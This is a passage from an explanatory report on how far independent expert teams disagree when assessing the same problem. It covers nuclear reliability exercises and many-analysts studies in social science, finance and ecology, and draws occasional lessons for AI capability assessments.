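In the third round, the teams only had to estimate the probability of one precisely defined mistake, and every other step of the analysis had been done for them. Their estimates were closer together than in the second round but still differed considerably. Some teams used different THERP tables, and those that used the same table often picked different entries from it. Boring and colleagues report that, across the whole exercise, the probabilities were in many cases several orders of magnitude apart even after the organisers had eliminated differences in modelling.

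This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a standard method will be enough to make teams agree. An analyst using a table of error probabilities still has to decide which line describes the situation, even though the table looks objective. An AI assessor makes a similar decision when matching a test result to a level in a published capability scale.

Some of the agreement in the exercise was also weaker than it looked. THERP and SLIM gave similar answers, but SLIM has to be calibrated against tasks with known probabilities, and several teams took those probabilities from THERP. More detailed analysis didn't help, because the teams that divided the work most finely tended to overlook the most important errors, and they relied on details that nobody could properly infer from the documents.

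In the other task, a reactor lost its outside power supply and shut down. Operators had 40 minutes to diagnose the problem and choose a response before the water in the steam generators fell to a critical level. This time the organisers let teams choose both how to model the task and which method to use. The teams again broke the task down differently and got considerably different probabilities. Results from Human Cognitive Reliability, a method designed for decisions under time pressure, varied more than results from THERP.

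Boring and colleagues point out two gaps in the exercise. It compared single figures without error ranges, so some of the disagreements might have fallen within the teams' own uncertainty ranges. Amendola's finding makes it unlikely that this explains most of them, but nobody checked. The organisers also had no record of how often real operators made these mistakes, so they couldn't tell which team was closest. Later researchers filled this second gap by watching operating crews in simulators.

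### The same computer code in different hands

Engineers can check some of their predictions. When a large cooling pipe breaks, the metal tubes around the fuel, called cladding, heat up until emergency water floods the core. Regulators limit how hot the cladding may get, and engineers use large computer codes to predict its peak temperature. The codes' equations for steam and water are approximate and don't cover every interaction between the two, so the user has to supply what is missing.

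The BEMUSE programme, which the OECD ran from 2004 to 2010, tested how well different organisations could simulate a reactor accident and estimate the uncertainty in their results. *Main Results of the OECD Best Estimate Methods, Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation* (Glaeser, D'Auria and colleagues, 2011) describes two exercises. In one, the teams simulated a pipe-break test that had been run at LOFT, an experimental facility with a real nuclear core, so their results could be compared with measurements. In the other, they simulated the same kind of accident at the Zion nuclear power plant, for which there were no measurements.

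Nearly all the teams used the same statistical method to estimate an error range. A team lists the inputs it is unsure about and gives each a range, then runs the code many times, drawing a new random value for each input every time. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of uncertain inputs. If a team does 59 runs, the chance that all the results fall below the true 95th percentile of its own distribution is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the highest result is at or above that percentile. The mathematics is sound, but it accounts only for the inputs and ranges that the team chose, and in the LOFT exercise each team chose its own.

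The resulting error ranges differed greatly in width. For the first temperature peak at LOFT, the narrowest range covered 138 °C and the widest 471 °C. For the second peak, the narrowest covered 127 °C and the widest 599 °C. The upper limits, which regulators compare with the legal maximum, differed by up to 150 °C for the first peak and 200 °C for the second.

Three of the ten teams ran the same version of the RELAP5 code. For the first peak, one of the three, from the Polytechnic University of Catalonia, had the third-narrowest range of all the teams, and the measured temperature fell outside it. Another, from the Korean regulator's institute KINS, had the widest range. KINS traced its very low lower limit to one input that overstated how well heat crosses the gap between the fuel and its cladding. Reactor engineers call this kind of variation the user effect. People running the same code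 get different answers because they interpret the problem differently or choose different settings.

Ten teams each gave ranges for four quantities: the two temperature peaks and the times of two events. Based on counts from Glaeser and colleagues, the measured value fell outside six of the 40 ranges. If the ranges had worked as intended, no more than about four misses would be expected. Six is not far above that, but the teams were recalculating an old test whose results were already available. In four of the six misses, the team's upper limit for when the emergency tanks began to inject water was too early.

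Because of the LOFT results, the organisers gave the teams less freedom for Zion. Three teams drew up a common list of uncertain inputs, with a range for each, and the organisers strongly recommended that everyone use it. The teams' best estimates of the peak temperature ran from 912 °C to 1,053 °C, a gap of 141 °C, which was smaller than at LOFT. But the error ranges of all fourteen participants overlapped by only 17 °C, from 948 °C to 965 °C. That overlap depends only on the two most extreme teams, so it exaggerates how much the group disagreed. Still, if the true temperature was outside the overlap, at least one team's range missed it.

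Three participants included only the listed inputs and left out uncertainty about the code's own physical models. A common list may make teams' analyses more alike, but a team that treats the list as complete will understate its uncertainty.

### Have the teams moved closer together?

In a more recent exercise, six organisations modelled the same simplified plant between 2017 and 2021 for DIGMAP, a project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. They concentrated on the digital system that detects trouble and sends signals to shut the reactor down and start the emergency equipment. The system had two subsystems, and the teams calculated everything twice, once assuming that one cause could disable both and once assuming that this was impossible. The results below come from *International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C* (Porthin, Shin and colleagues, 2023).

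| Team | Basic failures in the model | Shutdown signal failures per million demands, shared causes possible | Same, subsystems independent | Core damage per million reactor-years, shared causes possible | Same, subsystems independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDF (France) | 64 | 250 | 0.28 | 63.3 | 50.8 |
| GRS (Germany) | 460 | 321 | 0.16 | 66.8 | 50.8 |
| KAERI (South Korea) | 2,664 | 238 | 0.33 | 62.8 | 50.9 |
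| NRG (Netherlands) | 5,546 | 540 | 0.34 | 77.8 | 50.9 |
| UJV (Czech Republic) | 5,857 | 450 | 0.12 | 73.0 | 51.0 |
| VTT (Finland) | 72 | 237 | 0.25 | 63.2 | 50.8 |

When the subsystems can fail from shared causes, the highest core damage frequency is only 24% above the lowest. The figures are this close largely because all six teams used the same models of the pumps and valves. The digital system adds very little to the risk when the subsystems are independent, so roughly 51 of the 63 to 78 accidents per million years come from those common models. Subtracting each team's figure for independent subsystems leaves between 12 and 27 accidents per million years, so the highest remainder is 2.3 times the lowest. The teams' figures for the shutdown signal differ by the same factor.

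A factor of 2.3 is much closer agreement than at the ammonia store, where the highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of 12 even for the accident the teams agreed on most. The size of the model made little difference. EDF's model included 64 basic failures and KAERI's included 2,664, yet their figures for the shutdown signal were within about 5% of each other.

The remaining differences had specific causes. The system had 16 identical modules for reading sensors, and there are more than 65,000 ways for two or more of them to fail together. No available software could handle them all. NRG and UJV used a shortcut in their program that treated any failure of four or more modules as a failure of all 16, although most such failures would not disable the system. This made the modules' contribution to the risk about ten times larger than in the other models. The other teams used different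 workarounds, such as adding up the combinations in a spreadsheet or treating the modules as eight pairs.

The teams also interpreted the same input differently. They all had a figure for the probability that a piece of software would fail. Most applied it to each software module, but UJV took it as the total for all the modules and divided it among them. Nobody had made an arithmetical mistake here, but the comparison did expose mistakes elsewhere, including a confusion over units in the failure data, and the teams corrected them before publication.

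These figures are therefore not what six teams would produce on their own. All the teams used the same failure rates, which were invented for the exercise. They also met to clarify the plant description, and they adjusted some inputs after seeing early results. Porthin and colleagues report "an extreme variability of results" in the first comparison, which arose because each team had decided for itself which components could fail from a shared cause. This variability could have hidden everything else, so the teams agreed on a common, cautious definition of those components.

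In the table, assuming full independence instead of shared causes lowers each team's figure for the shutdown signal by a factor of between 700 and 3,800. All the other choices that the six teams made differently together account for a factor of 2.3. Porthin and colleagues say that both assumptions have their merits.

AI developers who rely on several layers of protection face the same problem. If a model's training, an input filter and an output filter each stop 99% of dangerous requests, and they fail independently, one dangerous request in a million gets through. If a trick that defeats one layer usually defeats the others, the figure could be closer to one in a hundred. Two assessors who agree on how well each layer performs could therefore differ by a factor of thousands in their estimates of how many dangerous requests get past all three.

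It is hard to say whether the spread has shrunk since the 1980s, because the exercises differed in what the teams shared. In the last round of the human-error exercise, the teams shared a model but had to find their own numbers, while the DIGMAP teams shared the numbers and built their own models. The small spread in DIGMAP is good evidence that experienced teams can now reproduce each other's work once they have agreed on the main assumptions. It isn't evidence that they would choose the same assumptions independently, and the first comparison suggests that they wouldn't.

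*OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)* (Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith, 2026) describes the latest results, from an exercise in which six organisations each used a different code to calculate the consequences of an invented radioactive release. The calculations covered 12 kinds of weather and distances of up to 100 km. The codes' results agreed well on how the plume would spread in unstable air and less well in stable air. They differed most on the dose people would get from contaminated food, for which each code used different assumptions about the food chain. The user effect significantly influenced the results here too, and reducing it took three rounds of calculation and clarification. A follow-up to DIGMAP, with five organisations and a more realistic plant, is due to finish by the end of 2026.

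A regulator or company that commissions a single assessment gets a result that resembles a first-round answer, produced before the teams have compared their work. The published figures from exercises like DIGMAP come from the last round. Anyone who organises a similar exercise for AI models should also publish the teams' first answers, because they better indicate how far one assessment can be trusted.

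## Does the spread come from the method or from the people applying it?

After the 1980s human-error exercise, two studies compared teams' predictions with what real crews did in a simulator. In the second, several teams also applied the same method, so the organisers could begin to separate the effect of the method from that of the people using it.

### Thirteen teams with thirteen methods

In the International HRA Empirical Study, fourteen crews of licensed operators faced an easy and a hard version of each of two accidents in a control-room simulator in Halden, Norway. (HRA is human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people will fail at defined tasks.) Both accidents involved steam generators, which use hot reactor water to turn a separate supply of water, called feedwater, into steam. In one, a steam generator tube bursts, and in the other, the steam generators lose their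 feedwater.

Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how likely crews were to fail at 13 defined actions. Every team got the same documents and the answers to the other teams' questions. The teams used 13 methods in total, according to *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods* by Forester, Dang and colleagues. One team used two methods, and SPAR-H was the only method that two teams used.

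In *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, Liao, Forester and colleagues (2016) dropped the highest and lowest estimates of human error probability for each action. The remaining estimates still differed by a factor of about 30 to 100 for the burst tube and about 10 for the lost feedwater. No method was consistently the most pessimistic or the most optimistic, and the methods ranked the actions in different orders.

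Nearly every method had only one team using it, so nobody can tell how much of this spread came from the methods and how much from the teams. AI testers who each use their own in-house software have the same problem when their scores differ.

The crews' results exposed some errors that many teams shared, which comparing the teams only with each other would not have revealed. In the hard version of the feedwater accident, faulty gauges showed water in steam generators that were running dry, and seven of ten crews started emergency cooling too late. The teams also had to estimate how likely a crew that had started late was to miss a second deadline, 25 minutes after the generators dried out. Many assumed that one failure makes the next more likely, and none assumed the opposite. But all seven crews met the second deadline, most of them soon after missing the first, and many teams' estimates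 were too high to fit that result.

### Nine teams, four methods and four crews

The follow-up used the training simulator of an American nuclear plant. Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) give the full account in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*. Nine teams took part and used four methods:

- ASEP, in which a curve converts the time available for diagnosis into a probability of failure (two teams);
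- SPAR-H, in which analysts multiply a basic probability by ratings for factors such as stress and complexity (two teams);
- ATHEANA, in which analysts work out how an accident could unfold and experts then judge the probabilities (two teams);
- an approach from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) that combines decision trees with a time curve (two teams, plus a third that used a similar hybrid).

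This time the analysts visited the plant, watched a crew train and interviewed instructors. The organisers summarised the predictions before they saw how the crews had performed.

| Action | Time available | Crews that failed | Failure probabilities that fit the result (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the reactor coolant pumps and start a backup pump to protect their seals, amid many other alarms | 7–9 minutes | 4 of 4 | 0.64 to 1.00 |
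| Isolate a burst tube while still dealing with a loss of feedwater | about 40 minutes | 3 of 4 | 0.35 to 0.95 |
| Start emergency cooling while a gauge shows a flow of water that isn't reaching the steam generators | 45 minutes | 0 of 4 | 0.0005 to 0.36 |
| Isolate a burst tube with no complications | 2–3 hours | 0 of 3 | 0.0006 to 0.44 |

(Forester and colleagues print the third upper limit as 0.036, which must be a typo for 0.362 because it is below their median of 0.052.) Teams also made predictions for a fifth action, but no crew faced the situation that required it.

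The failures were less serious than they sound. All four crews stopped the coolant pumps, three of them before the seals got too hot, but none started the backup pump. The organisers had made some criteria stricter than in an ordinary risk analysis to make success or failure clear.

*Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) found that, for most actions, teams using the same method gave estimates within about a factor of ten of each other. Across all nine teams, the estimates for each action typically spanned a factor of 10 to 30. The exception was the uncomplicated burst tube, which every team called the easiest action but for which their probabilities differed by a factor of about 1,000. Liao and colleagues suggest that analysts have no agreed baseline for how often people fail when conditions are good. Teams also have more room to disagree about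 rare failures, because a probability can't go above 1, which limits the spread for likely ones.

Most teams ranked the actions correctly by difficulty, although some reversed the two hardest. Many underestimated how likely crews were to fail to protect the pump seals. Many teams in the International study also set their estimates for the hardest actions too low.

### Where teams with the same method parted

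Forester and colleagues compared the teams' working, which shows how two groups could follow one method and get different answers.

Some differences came from how teams divided up the task. For the uncomplicated burst tube, one of the EPRI-type teams estimated separate probabilities for 14 steps in carrying out the response, while another did so for only two. The guidance gives little detail on how finely to divide an action. The two SPAR-H teams also differed, with one rating each action as a whole and the other rating subtasks and adding up the results.

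Teams then had to rate the conditions that affect performance. For the same uncomplicated burst tube, one SPAR-H team gave complexity a multiplier of 0.1 for diagnosis, and the other gave it 5. The first team also gave time a multiplier of 0.1 because there was plenty of it, while the second left time at its neutral value of 1. The method multiplies these ratings, so those two choices alone would make the second team's diagnosis figure 500 times the first's.

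The teams could disagree even on a yes-or-no question. When a tube burst during the feedwater accident, the water that crews were adding to the steam generator masked the signs of the leak. Analysts using the EPRI decision trees have to say whether the indications are accurate. One team answered yes because the instruments were working correctly. Another answered no because the readings would mislead the crew, and this answer added 0.06 to its estimate of the probability of failure.

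Teams also disagreed about recovery, the chance that a crew notices and corrects its own mistake. For the task of starting emergency cooling, one EPRI team gave full credit for recovery, which lowered its estimate of the chance of failure from about 0.10 to 0.032. A second team gave none, to be cautious. The hybrid team allowed for recovery from mistakes in carrying out the response but not from mistakes in diagnosing the problem.

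The final estimates of these three teams look reassuringly close:

| Team | Failure to diagnose or decide | Failure to carry out the response | Total | Share due to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid team | 0.0043 | 0.0077 | 0.0120 | 36% |
| EPRI team without recovery | 0.0062 | 0.0043 | 0.0105 | 59% |
| EPRI team with recovery | 0.0310 | 0.0011 | 0.0321 | 97% |

The totals are within about a factor of three, but each component differs by a factor of seven, in opposite directions. A plant manager trying to reduce the risk would therefore get different advice from each team. The last team's figures support improving the indicators and procedures that help a crew understand the problem, while the hybrid team's give more support to practice in carrying out the response. Forester and colleagues concede that some of the agreement between teams using the same method may have been "somewhat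 serendipitous".

### How 13 minutes became a factor of 27

Timing was a large source of disagreement because several methods convert time directly into probability. The two ASEP teams' estimates for emergency cooling illustrate this.

The crew has 45 minutes after the reactor shuts down. An analyst subtracts the estimated time the crew needs to carry out the response and treats the rest as time for diagnosis. One team arrived at 23 minutes for diagnosis and the other at 36, which implies that they allowed 22 and 9 minutes for everything else. One reason for the gap is that the first team thought crews would have to work through many of the steps in the procedures, while the second counted only a few key ones.

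ASEP's standard curve gives a probability of 0.0133 for failing to diagnose the problem within 23 minutes, and 0.0005 for 36 minutes. The 13-minute difference changes the probability by a factor of 27. Forester and colleagues call this two orders of magnitude, but it is closer to one and a half. On average, each minute lost in this range raises the probability by about 29%.

The second team then gave the crews credit for their training and switched to a more optimistic curve, which lowered its figure to 0.00004. The first team stayed on the standard curve because it thought the diagnosis would be difficult. Together, the two choices made the teams' figures for this part of the estimate differ more than 300-fold. Both teams considered a failed diagnosis unlikely, so the difference might not change a decision about this action alone.

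It could easily change one about the pump seals. With the time curve in the EPRI approach, the difference between 7 and 9 minutes was enough to switch the probability between 0.01 and 1, depending on which side of the deadline an analyst expected crews to finish. One team estimated that crews would need 6 minutes, and another estimated 8.5. In the simulator, the seals reached their temperature limit after 7.4 to 8.5 minutes, so the deadline varied by about a minute from crew to crew. Nobody can estimate human response times that precisely from documents and interviews.

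In some cases, the interviews made the assessments worse. Two teams accepted an instructor's claim that protecting the seals would be easy. A third asked instructors to talk through the procedure step by step, and concluded that crews would have trouble. They did, because they didn't reach the relevant step in time. All three teams had access to the plant's experts, but whether they got useful information depended on how they asked for it.

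### What so few crews and teams can show

Four crews are enough to show that an estimated failure probability was much too low. If each crew had a 10% chance of failing to protect the seals, independently of the others, all four would fail in only one of 10,000 repetitions of the study. Even with a 40% chance, all four would fail less than 3% of the time. But the crews came from one plant and shared its training, which had not covered this combination of faults. The result is therefore strong evidence that many teams were too optimistic about these crews, but weaker evidence about crews elsewhere.

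For the easy actions, the crews' results are almost no evidence of which team was right. Four crews would all succeed 66% of the time if the failure probability were 1 in 10, and 99.6% of the time if it were 1 in 1,000. Showing with 95% confidence that a probability is below 1 in 100 would take 299 crews with no failures. Most predictions that matter in a reactor risk analysis are at least as low as 1 in 100, so simulator studies of this size can't check them.

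The correct rankings are better evidence of skill, since a team guessing at random would have only a 1 in 24 chance of putting four actions in the right order. But the organisers had made part of the order fairly obvious by including one accident with no complications and hours to respond.

The evidence on how much the analysts contribute to the spread is also limited. With nine teams in four method groups, only 9 − 4 = 5 degrees of freedom remain for estimating how much teams using the same method differ on any one action. If the estimated standard deviation were a factor of 3, and the logs of the estimates were normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from a factor of 2 to 15. The other actions add less information than they seem to, because the same teams analysed them all.

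It isn't clear that sharing a method brought teams closer together. Nine results tend to cover a wider range than two. If the method made no difference and the nine teams' results spanned a factor of 10 to 30, two teams picked at random would typically differ by a factor of 2.4 to 3.7. Teams that shared a method reportedly differed by about a factor of ten or less, which is too imprecise to show whether they agreed more closely than random pairs would. Forester and colleagues say that two or three teams per method can't provide conclusive evidence about any method's consistency or accuracy.

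Each team also used only one method, so the apparent effect of a method includes the habits of the two or three teams that used it. A better design would have every team analyse the actions with at least two methods. AI testers could do this with fairly little extra work by having each team run both its own test software and another team's.

Adding more teams would not fully separate the effects of the method from those of the analysts, because the two overlap. ASEP allows analysts to estimate errors in carrying out a response with either its own rules or the older THERP tables. The team that used the tables consistently got figures about ten times higher for this part than the team that used the rules. One could attribute this difference to the analysts' choices or to the method for allowing both options. Similarly, one ATHEANA team spent 250 hours on its analysis and the other 90, partly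 because the first went beyond the guidance and the second simplified it. Forester and colleagues sort the causes of disagreement into those due to methods, analysts or both, but another group could reasonably sort them differently.

Teams using the same method still disagreed a lot, as they did in the 1980s exercise. Much of the disagreement here comes from identifiable decisions that the method leaves open. The study doesn't give a reliable percentage for how much of the disagreement comes from the analysts.

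### Why the teams were closer in the second study

Except in the uncomplicated burst-tube scenario, predictions varied less in the American study than in the International one. Forester and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Some analysts had taken part in both studies, and most of the others knew the results of the first. The teams may have been better at predicting American crews than European ones, but there is no strong evidence for this because the two sets of crews varied to a similar degree. Finally, the plant visits gave teams better information, even if the teams interpreted some of it differently.

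A fourth possible explanation is that the number of methods fell from thirteen to four. If methods differ, using fewer of them should reduce the spread.

The timing of the change favours learning as the explanation. The ranges can be converted into approximate standard deviations by assuming a bell curve on the log scale and allowing for the number of teams and for the extremes that Liao and colleagues dropped. In the International study, the standard deviation is a factor of about 4 to 7 for the burst tube and about 2.6 for the lost feedwater. For most actions in the American study, it is between 2 and 3. So the teams had already moved closer together during the International study, before anyone had visited a plant, predicted how an American crew would perform or cut the number of methods.

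Between those two phases, the teams had seen how their burst-tube predictions compared with the crews' performance. In *Lessons Learned on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, Forester, Lois and colleagues report that several teams had assumed a crew no longer had to diagnose anything once it was following the right procedure. In SPAR-H, this assumption lowers the basic probability of failure tenfold. The simulator runs showed that crews still interpreted readings and made decisions while following procedures, and at least some teams then included this in their feedwater predictions.

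Another explanation, besides learning, is that the feedwater actions were more alike. They all involved starting the same emergency cooling by different deadlines, while the burst tube required a series of different tasks. The lessons didn't make every prediction more accurate. Some burst-tube estimates had been too optimistic, while the feedwater estimates tended to be too pessimistic.

If learning did bring the teams' estimates closer together, the smaller spread applies to analysts who have seen how their colleagues' predictions turned out. A plant that hires analysts without that experience can expect a spread closer to the one for the burst tube.

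## What happens when many research teams analyse the same data?

The reactor studies compared between six and fifteen teams, which is too few to measure precisely how widely their results vary. Many-analysts studies can recruit far more teams, because each needs only a dataset, a question and some weeks of work. They also isolate the analysis from the rest of an assessment, because every team starts from the same data.

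### Red cards and brain scans

In the best-known early study, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of football matches and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to players with darker skin. Each team used a different statistical model, and the estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for darker-skinned players to almost three times the odds. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant bias against darker-skinned players.

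Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same set of brain scans, taken while people decided whether to accept gambles. The teams answered yes or no to nine predictions about activity in particular brain regions. On four of the predictions, at least 84% of the teams gave the same answer. On the other five, between 21% and 37% said yes. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a later many-analysts study in epidemiology, attributes some of this disagreement to the teams' software and to how they corrected for running many tests at once.

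### Seventy-three teams on immigration and welfare

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams got data from an international survey that covered 31 countries in up to five years between 1985 and 2016, with six questions about what governments should provide, such as pensions, jobs and health care. The teams also got yearly figures for the share of immigrants in each country and the net change in that share.

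Each team first reproduced a published analysis, then submitted a plan for its own analysis before running it. The organisers promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, whatever they found, so teams had less reason to look for a striking result.

Seventy-one teams produced numerical estimates from 1,253 models. One team ran a single model and another ran 124. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significantly different from zero.

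Sixteen teams drew a separate conclusion for each measure of immigration, which brought the number of conclusions to 89. Of these, 54 (61%) rejected the hypothesis, 23 (26%) supported it, and 12 (13%) held that the data couldn't test it. (The published figure for support is 28.5%, but 23 out of 89 is 25.8%, so someone probably swapped two digits.)

The share of a team's tests that backed its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in what teams concluded. The organisers had let each team decide what would count as support, and teams with similar results decided differently.

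### What "95% unexplained" means

Breznau and colleagues then tried to work out which choices had caused the results to differ. They went through every model and listed 166 decisions, such as how a team measured immigration or which countries it included. They also recorded the researchers' expertise and prior views. Together, these factors left 95.2% of the variance in the numerical results unexplained.

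Every difference between two teams' results came from something a team did differently, because running the same model twice on the same data gives the same number. Adding outside data, which the organisers allowed, was also a choice. The 95.2% measures how badly a list of decisions predicted the results, so it is not evidence that the analysts' choices hardly mattered.

A list of analysis decisions can predict teams' results poorly even when those decisions fully determine the results. Suppose each team chooses method A or B for handling outliers, and method C or D for weighting countries. The estimate is +1 if a team pairs A with C or B with D, and −1 if it uses either of the other two pairings. Averaged across the pairings, A and B give the same estimate, and so do C and D. A regression on the two separate choices therefore explains none of the variance.

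A regression can account for combinations of decisions only if there is enough data. Breznau and colleagues had to leave out 59 of the 166 decisions because only one or two teams had made them. The remaining decisions formed more than 5,500 possible pairs. With 87 cases at the team level, they judged that they could include at most seven pairs at a time.

Their own simulation is the best evidence on this point. It ran 2,304 versions of an analysis that differed only in their settings, so the settings caused all of the variance in the results. Yet 23 listed decisions explained only about 16% of that variance.

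*Reply to Engzell* (Breznau and Rinke, 2023) puts the variance between teams at 11.2% of the total, so it would be wrong to conclude that 95% of the variance lay between teams. The other 89% lay between models that the same team had run. Much of that is hardly disagreement, because a team that runs the same model on attitudes to pensions and attitudes to unemployment can expect two different answers. Pensions and unemployment are separate items, like the separate accidents at the ammonia store.

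So neither 95% nor 11% is an analysts' share in the sense used for the ammonia store. To calculate one, the organisers would have needed a single preferred estimate from each team for each of the six survey questions. Holzmeister and colleagues left the study out of their review of many-analysts research, *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (2024), because it wasn't clear which of a team's estimates to use.

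### Small differences and opposite verdicts

Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, question whether the immigration results varied much. In 90% of the models, a one-unit increase in immigration was associated with a change in support of less than 0.037 standard deviations in either direction. By the usual conventions, an effect has to be about five times that size to count as small. With tens of thousands of survey answers, even a tiny estimate can be statistically significant, so two teams could get nearly the same estimate and only one of them find it significant.

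Mathur and colleagues also argue that much of the remaining variation may be ordinary statistical error. All the teams had the same dataset, but a team that drops three countries or adds a survey year analyses a slightly different part of it, so its estimate has a slightly different statistical error. When Mathur and colleagues removed the estimated statistical error, the range that held 90% of the effects shrank from ±0.037 to ±0.014. If the two distributions have the same shape, about a seventh of the variance is left.

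That correction probably goes too far. Standard methods for removing statistical error treat each estimate as if it came from its own sample. These teams shared one sample, so their errors would tend to move together and spread the estimates less than independent errors would. The true figure is probably between a seventh and the whole.

Either way, the objection is good on the size of the spread but weaker on its consequences. Someone who had commissioned only one of the 73 teams would have received a yes, a no or a "can't tell", depending on the team. An AI assessment that compares a score with a threshold has the same weakness when the model's score is close to the threshold.

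### The nonstandard error

Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Nonstandard Errors*, call the spread in estimates between teams the nonstandard error. They define it as the interquartile range of the teams' estimates, which is the width of the band that holds the middle half. It differs from the standard error, which describes how much an estimate would change with a new sample.

In the earlier model, yᵢ = m + tᵢ + eᵢ, the standard error measures the spread of eᵢ, and the nonstandard error is meant to measure the spread of tᵢ. In practice, the nonstandard error also includes a little of the variation in eᵢ, because teams that use the data differently get different chance errors. That part disappears as the dataset grows, leaving only the spread of tᵢ.

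The 164 finance teams analysed 720 million records from 17 years of trading in futures on a European share index. They estimated the average yearly percentage change in six features of the market. Menkveld and colleagues used the interquartile range to measure the spread of the estimates because a few were extreme. For market efficiency, the median estimate was a fall of 1.1% a year, but one team reported a rise of 74,491% a year.

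The table compares the nonstandard error with the interquartile range implied by the teams' median standard error. For a bell curve, that range is 1.35 standard errors.

| Feature of the market | Median estimate (% a year) | Nonstandard error (points) | Range expected from the standard error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency (how closely prices follow a random walk) | −1.1 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
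| Realised bid-ask spread, all orders | 0.0 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| Clients' share of trading volume | −3.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Realised bid-ask spread, client orders | 0.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Share of client orders placed at the market price | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Clients' gross trading revenue | 0.0 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 1.6 |

So the two kinds of error were similar in size. If they were independent and equal, the real uncertainty about one team's figure would be about 1.4 times its standard error.

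By a strict test of significance, 125 of the 164 teams found a change in the clients' share of volume, and 6 found a change in the clients' revenue.

The teams underestimated how much their estimates would differ. Menkveld and colleagues asked each team to predict the standard deviation of all the teams' estimates, and offered some of them money for a good prediction. On average the predictions were 72% too low. A few absurd outliers had inflated the actual standard deviation, but even after the organisers trimmed the extremes, at least three-quarters of the teams had guessed too low on five of the six questions. Slightly fewer than three-quarters had done so on the sixth, which was about the clients' share of volume.

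### How reasonable choices produced the spread

To find out why the teams' answers differed, Menkveld and colleagues listed the main choices the teams had faced and recalculated the answers for the combinations that teams had actually picked. Analysts call this a multiverse analysis.

One large source of disagreement was calculating simple percentage changes from frequent measurements. If a measure of inefficiency alternates between 1 and 2 every day, it has no long-term trend, but it rises by 100% one day and falls by 50% the next, an average rise of 25% a day. Over 250 trading days, that adds up to 6,250% a year. In the recalculation, teams that used simple percentage changes would typically have found that efficiency changed by −23,000% a year with daily data, −200% with monthly data and −4.6% with yearly data. Teams that used logarithms or fitted a straight line avoided the problem.

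Other choices changed what the teams were measuring. Efficiency means that prices move unpredictably, which a team can check over seconds or over months. Nearly all the analyses comparing one-second with one-minute price changes showed a decline in efficiency, while those comparing daily with monthly changes were split about evenly between decline and improvement.

The most influential choice for client revenue was the seemingly trivial one of whether to record a growing loss as a positive or a negative percentage change. A loss that grows from 100 to 150 is 50% larger, so 21% of the teams recorded such a change as positive, while the other 79% recorded it as negative. Each team may have thought there was only one way to do it.

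These few choices produced about as much spread as the teams had shown, but the recalculated estimates did not predict well what each team had reported. In the finance study, as in the immigration study, it was much easier to show that choices cause a spread than to identify which choice affected which team's estimate.

### Nestlings, seedlings and a hundred published claims

In *Same data, different analysts*, Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recruited 174 teams of ecologists and gave them two unpublished datasets, so no earlier result could guide them. The questions were whether blue tit nestlings grow less when they have more siblings, and whether grass cover affects how many eucalyptus seedlings establish themselves.

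For the blue tits, the 141 usable estimates averaged to a clear negative effect. They ranged almost continuously from a large negative effect to none, and a few were positive and statistically significant. For the eucalyptus, the 85 usable estimates averaged close to zero. Most were weakly negative or weakly positive, about a third were statistically significant in one direction or the other, and several were far from all the rest. Researchers in the same profession, given the same instructions, showed quite different patterns of disagreement on the two questions, so it would be unwise to assume that the spread found for one question applies to another.

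A possible flaw in all the studies so far is that the organisers chose the question. People who want to demonstrate disagreement may pick a topic on which researchers are known to disagree, or a dataset that allows unusually many approaches. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues dealt with this in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* by drawing 100 studies at random from several fields. The 457 researchers who took part, each working alone, carried out 504 reanalyses.

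Only 34% of the reanalyses produced an effect size within 0.05 standard deviations of the original study's, and 57% came within 0.2. The conclusions matched more often, with researchers reaching the same conclusion as the original study in 74% of the reanalyses. In 24% they found no effect or an unclear one, and in 2% they found an effect in the opposite direction.

Reanalysts unanimously confirmed 34 of the 100 claims. For 20 claims, no more than half of the reanalysts confirmed the result. If each reanalysis had had the same 74% chance of confirming its claim, all five reanalysts would have confirmed only about 22 claims (0.736⁵ ≈ 0.22), so the disagreement was concentrated in some of the claims. Reanalysts unanimously confirmed nearly half of the claims from experiments but less than a third of those from observational studies. The size of the dataset made no visible difference.

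The random sample largely resolves the worry about contested questions, because it shows that disagreement is also common in ordinary published work. Teams did split more evenly over immigration than reanalysts did over a typical claim. But the 74% figure may overstate agreement, because the reanalysts had the original paper and could follow its lead, and because the sample excluded studies whose data were unavailable or whose results had failed a basic check. Reanalysts also tended to find smaller effects, averaging 0.49 standard deviations, compared with 0.73 in the original papers. Either the original authors leaned towards larger effects or the reanalysts leaned towards smaller ones, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

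### Did the teams answer the same question?

Some critics say that the teams in these studies disagreed less about the answer than about what the question meant. Auspurg and Brüderl blamed most of the spread in the red-card study on its unclear question, which they found had four possible readings. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, makes the same complaint about the immigration study. Teams could combine several measures of immigration with six measures of support, and could compare countries with each other or with their own past. Each combination tests a slightly different hypothesis, so Engzell found the variation in results unsurprising. Engzell also thinks that survey data of this kind can't settle a causal question.

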